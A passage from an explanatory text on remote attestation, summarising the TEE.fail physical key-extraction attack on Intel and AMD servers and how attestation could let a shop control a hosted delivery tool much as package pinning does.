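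Someone with physical access to a server can steal the keys that sign its attestation reports. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory of servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They extracted secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports, and could then forge reports that passed the checks. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their protection covers. Customers therefore still have to trust the people who can open the machine, although there should be far fewer of them than people who can log in to it.

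Attestation would help most with hosted tools, because their operators can change them after a customer has approved them. If the shop's delivery tool ran on an attested server with published code, the shop could approve the measurement of that code and refuse to send order numbers if the measurement changed. The shop would then have roughly as much control over the tool as pinning gives it over a local package, and, as with pinning, it would have to approve every legitimate update.
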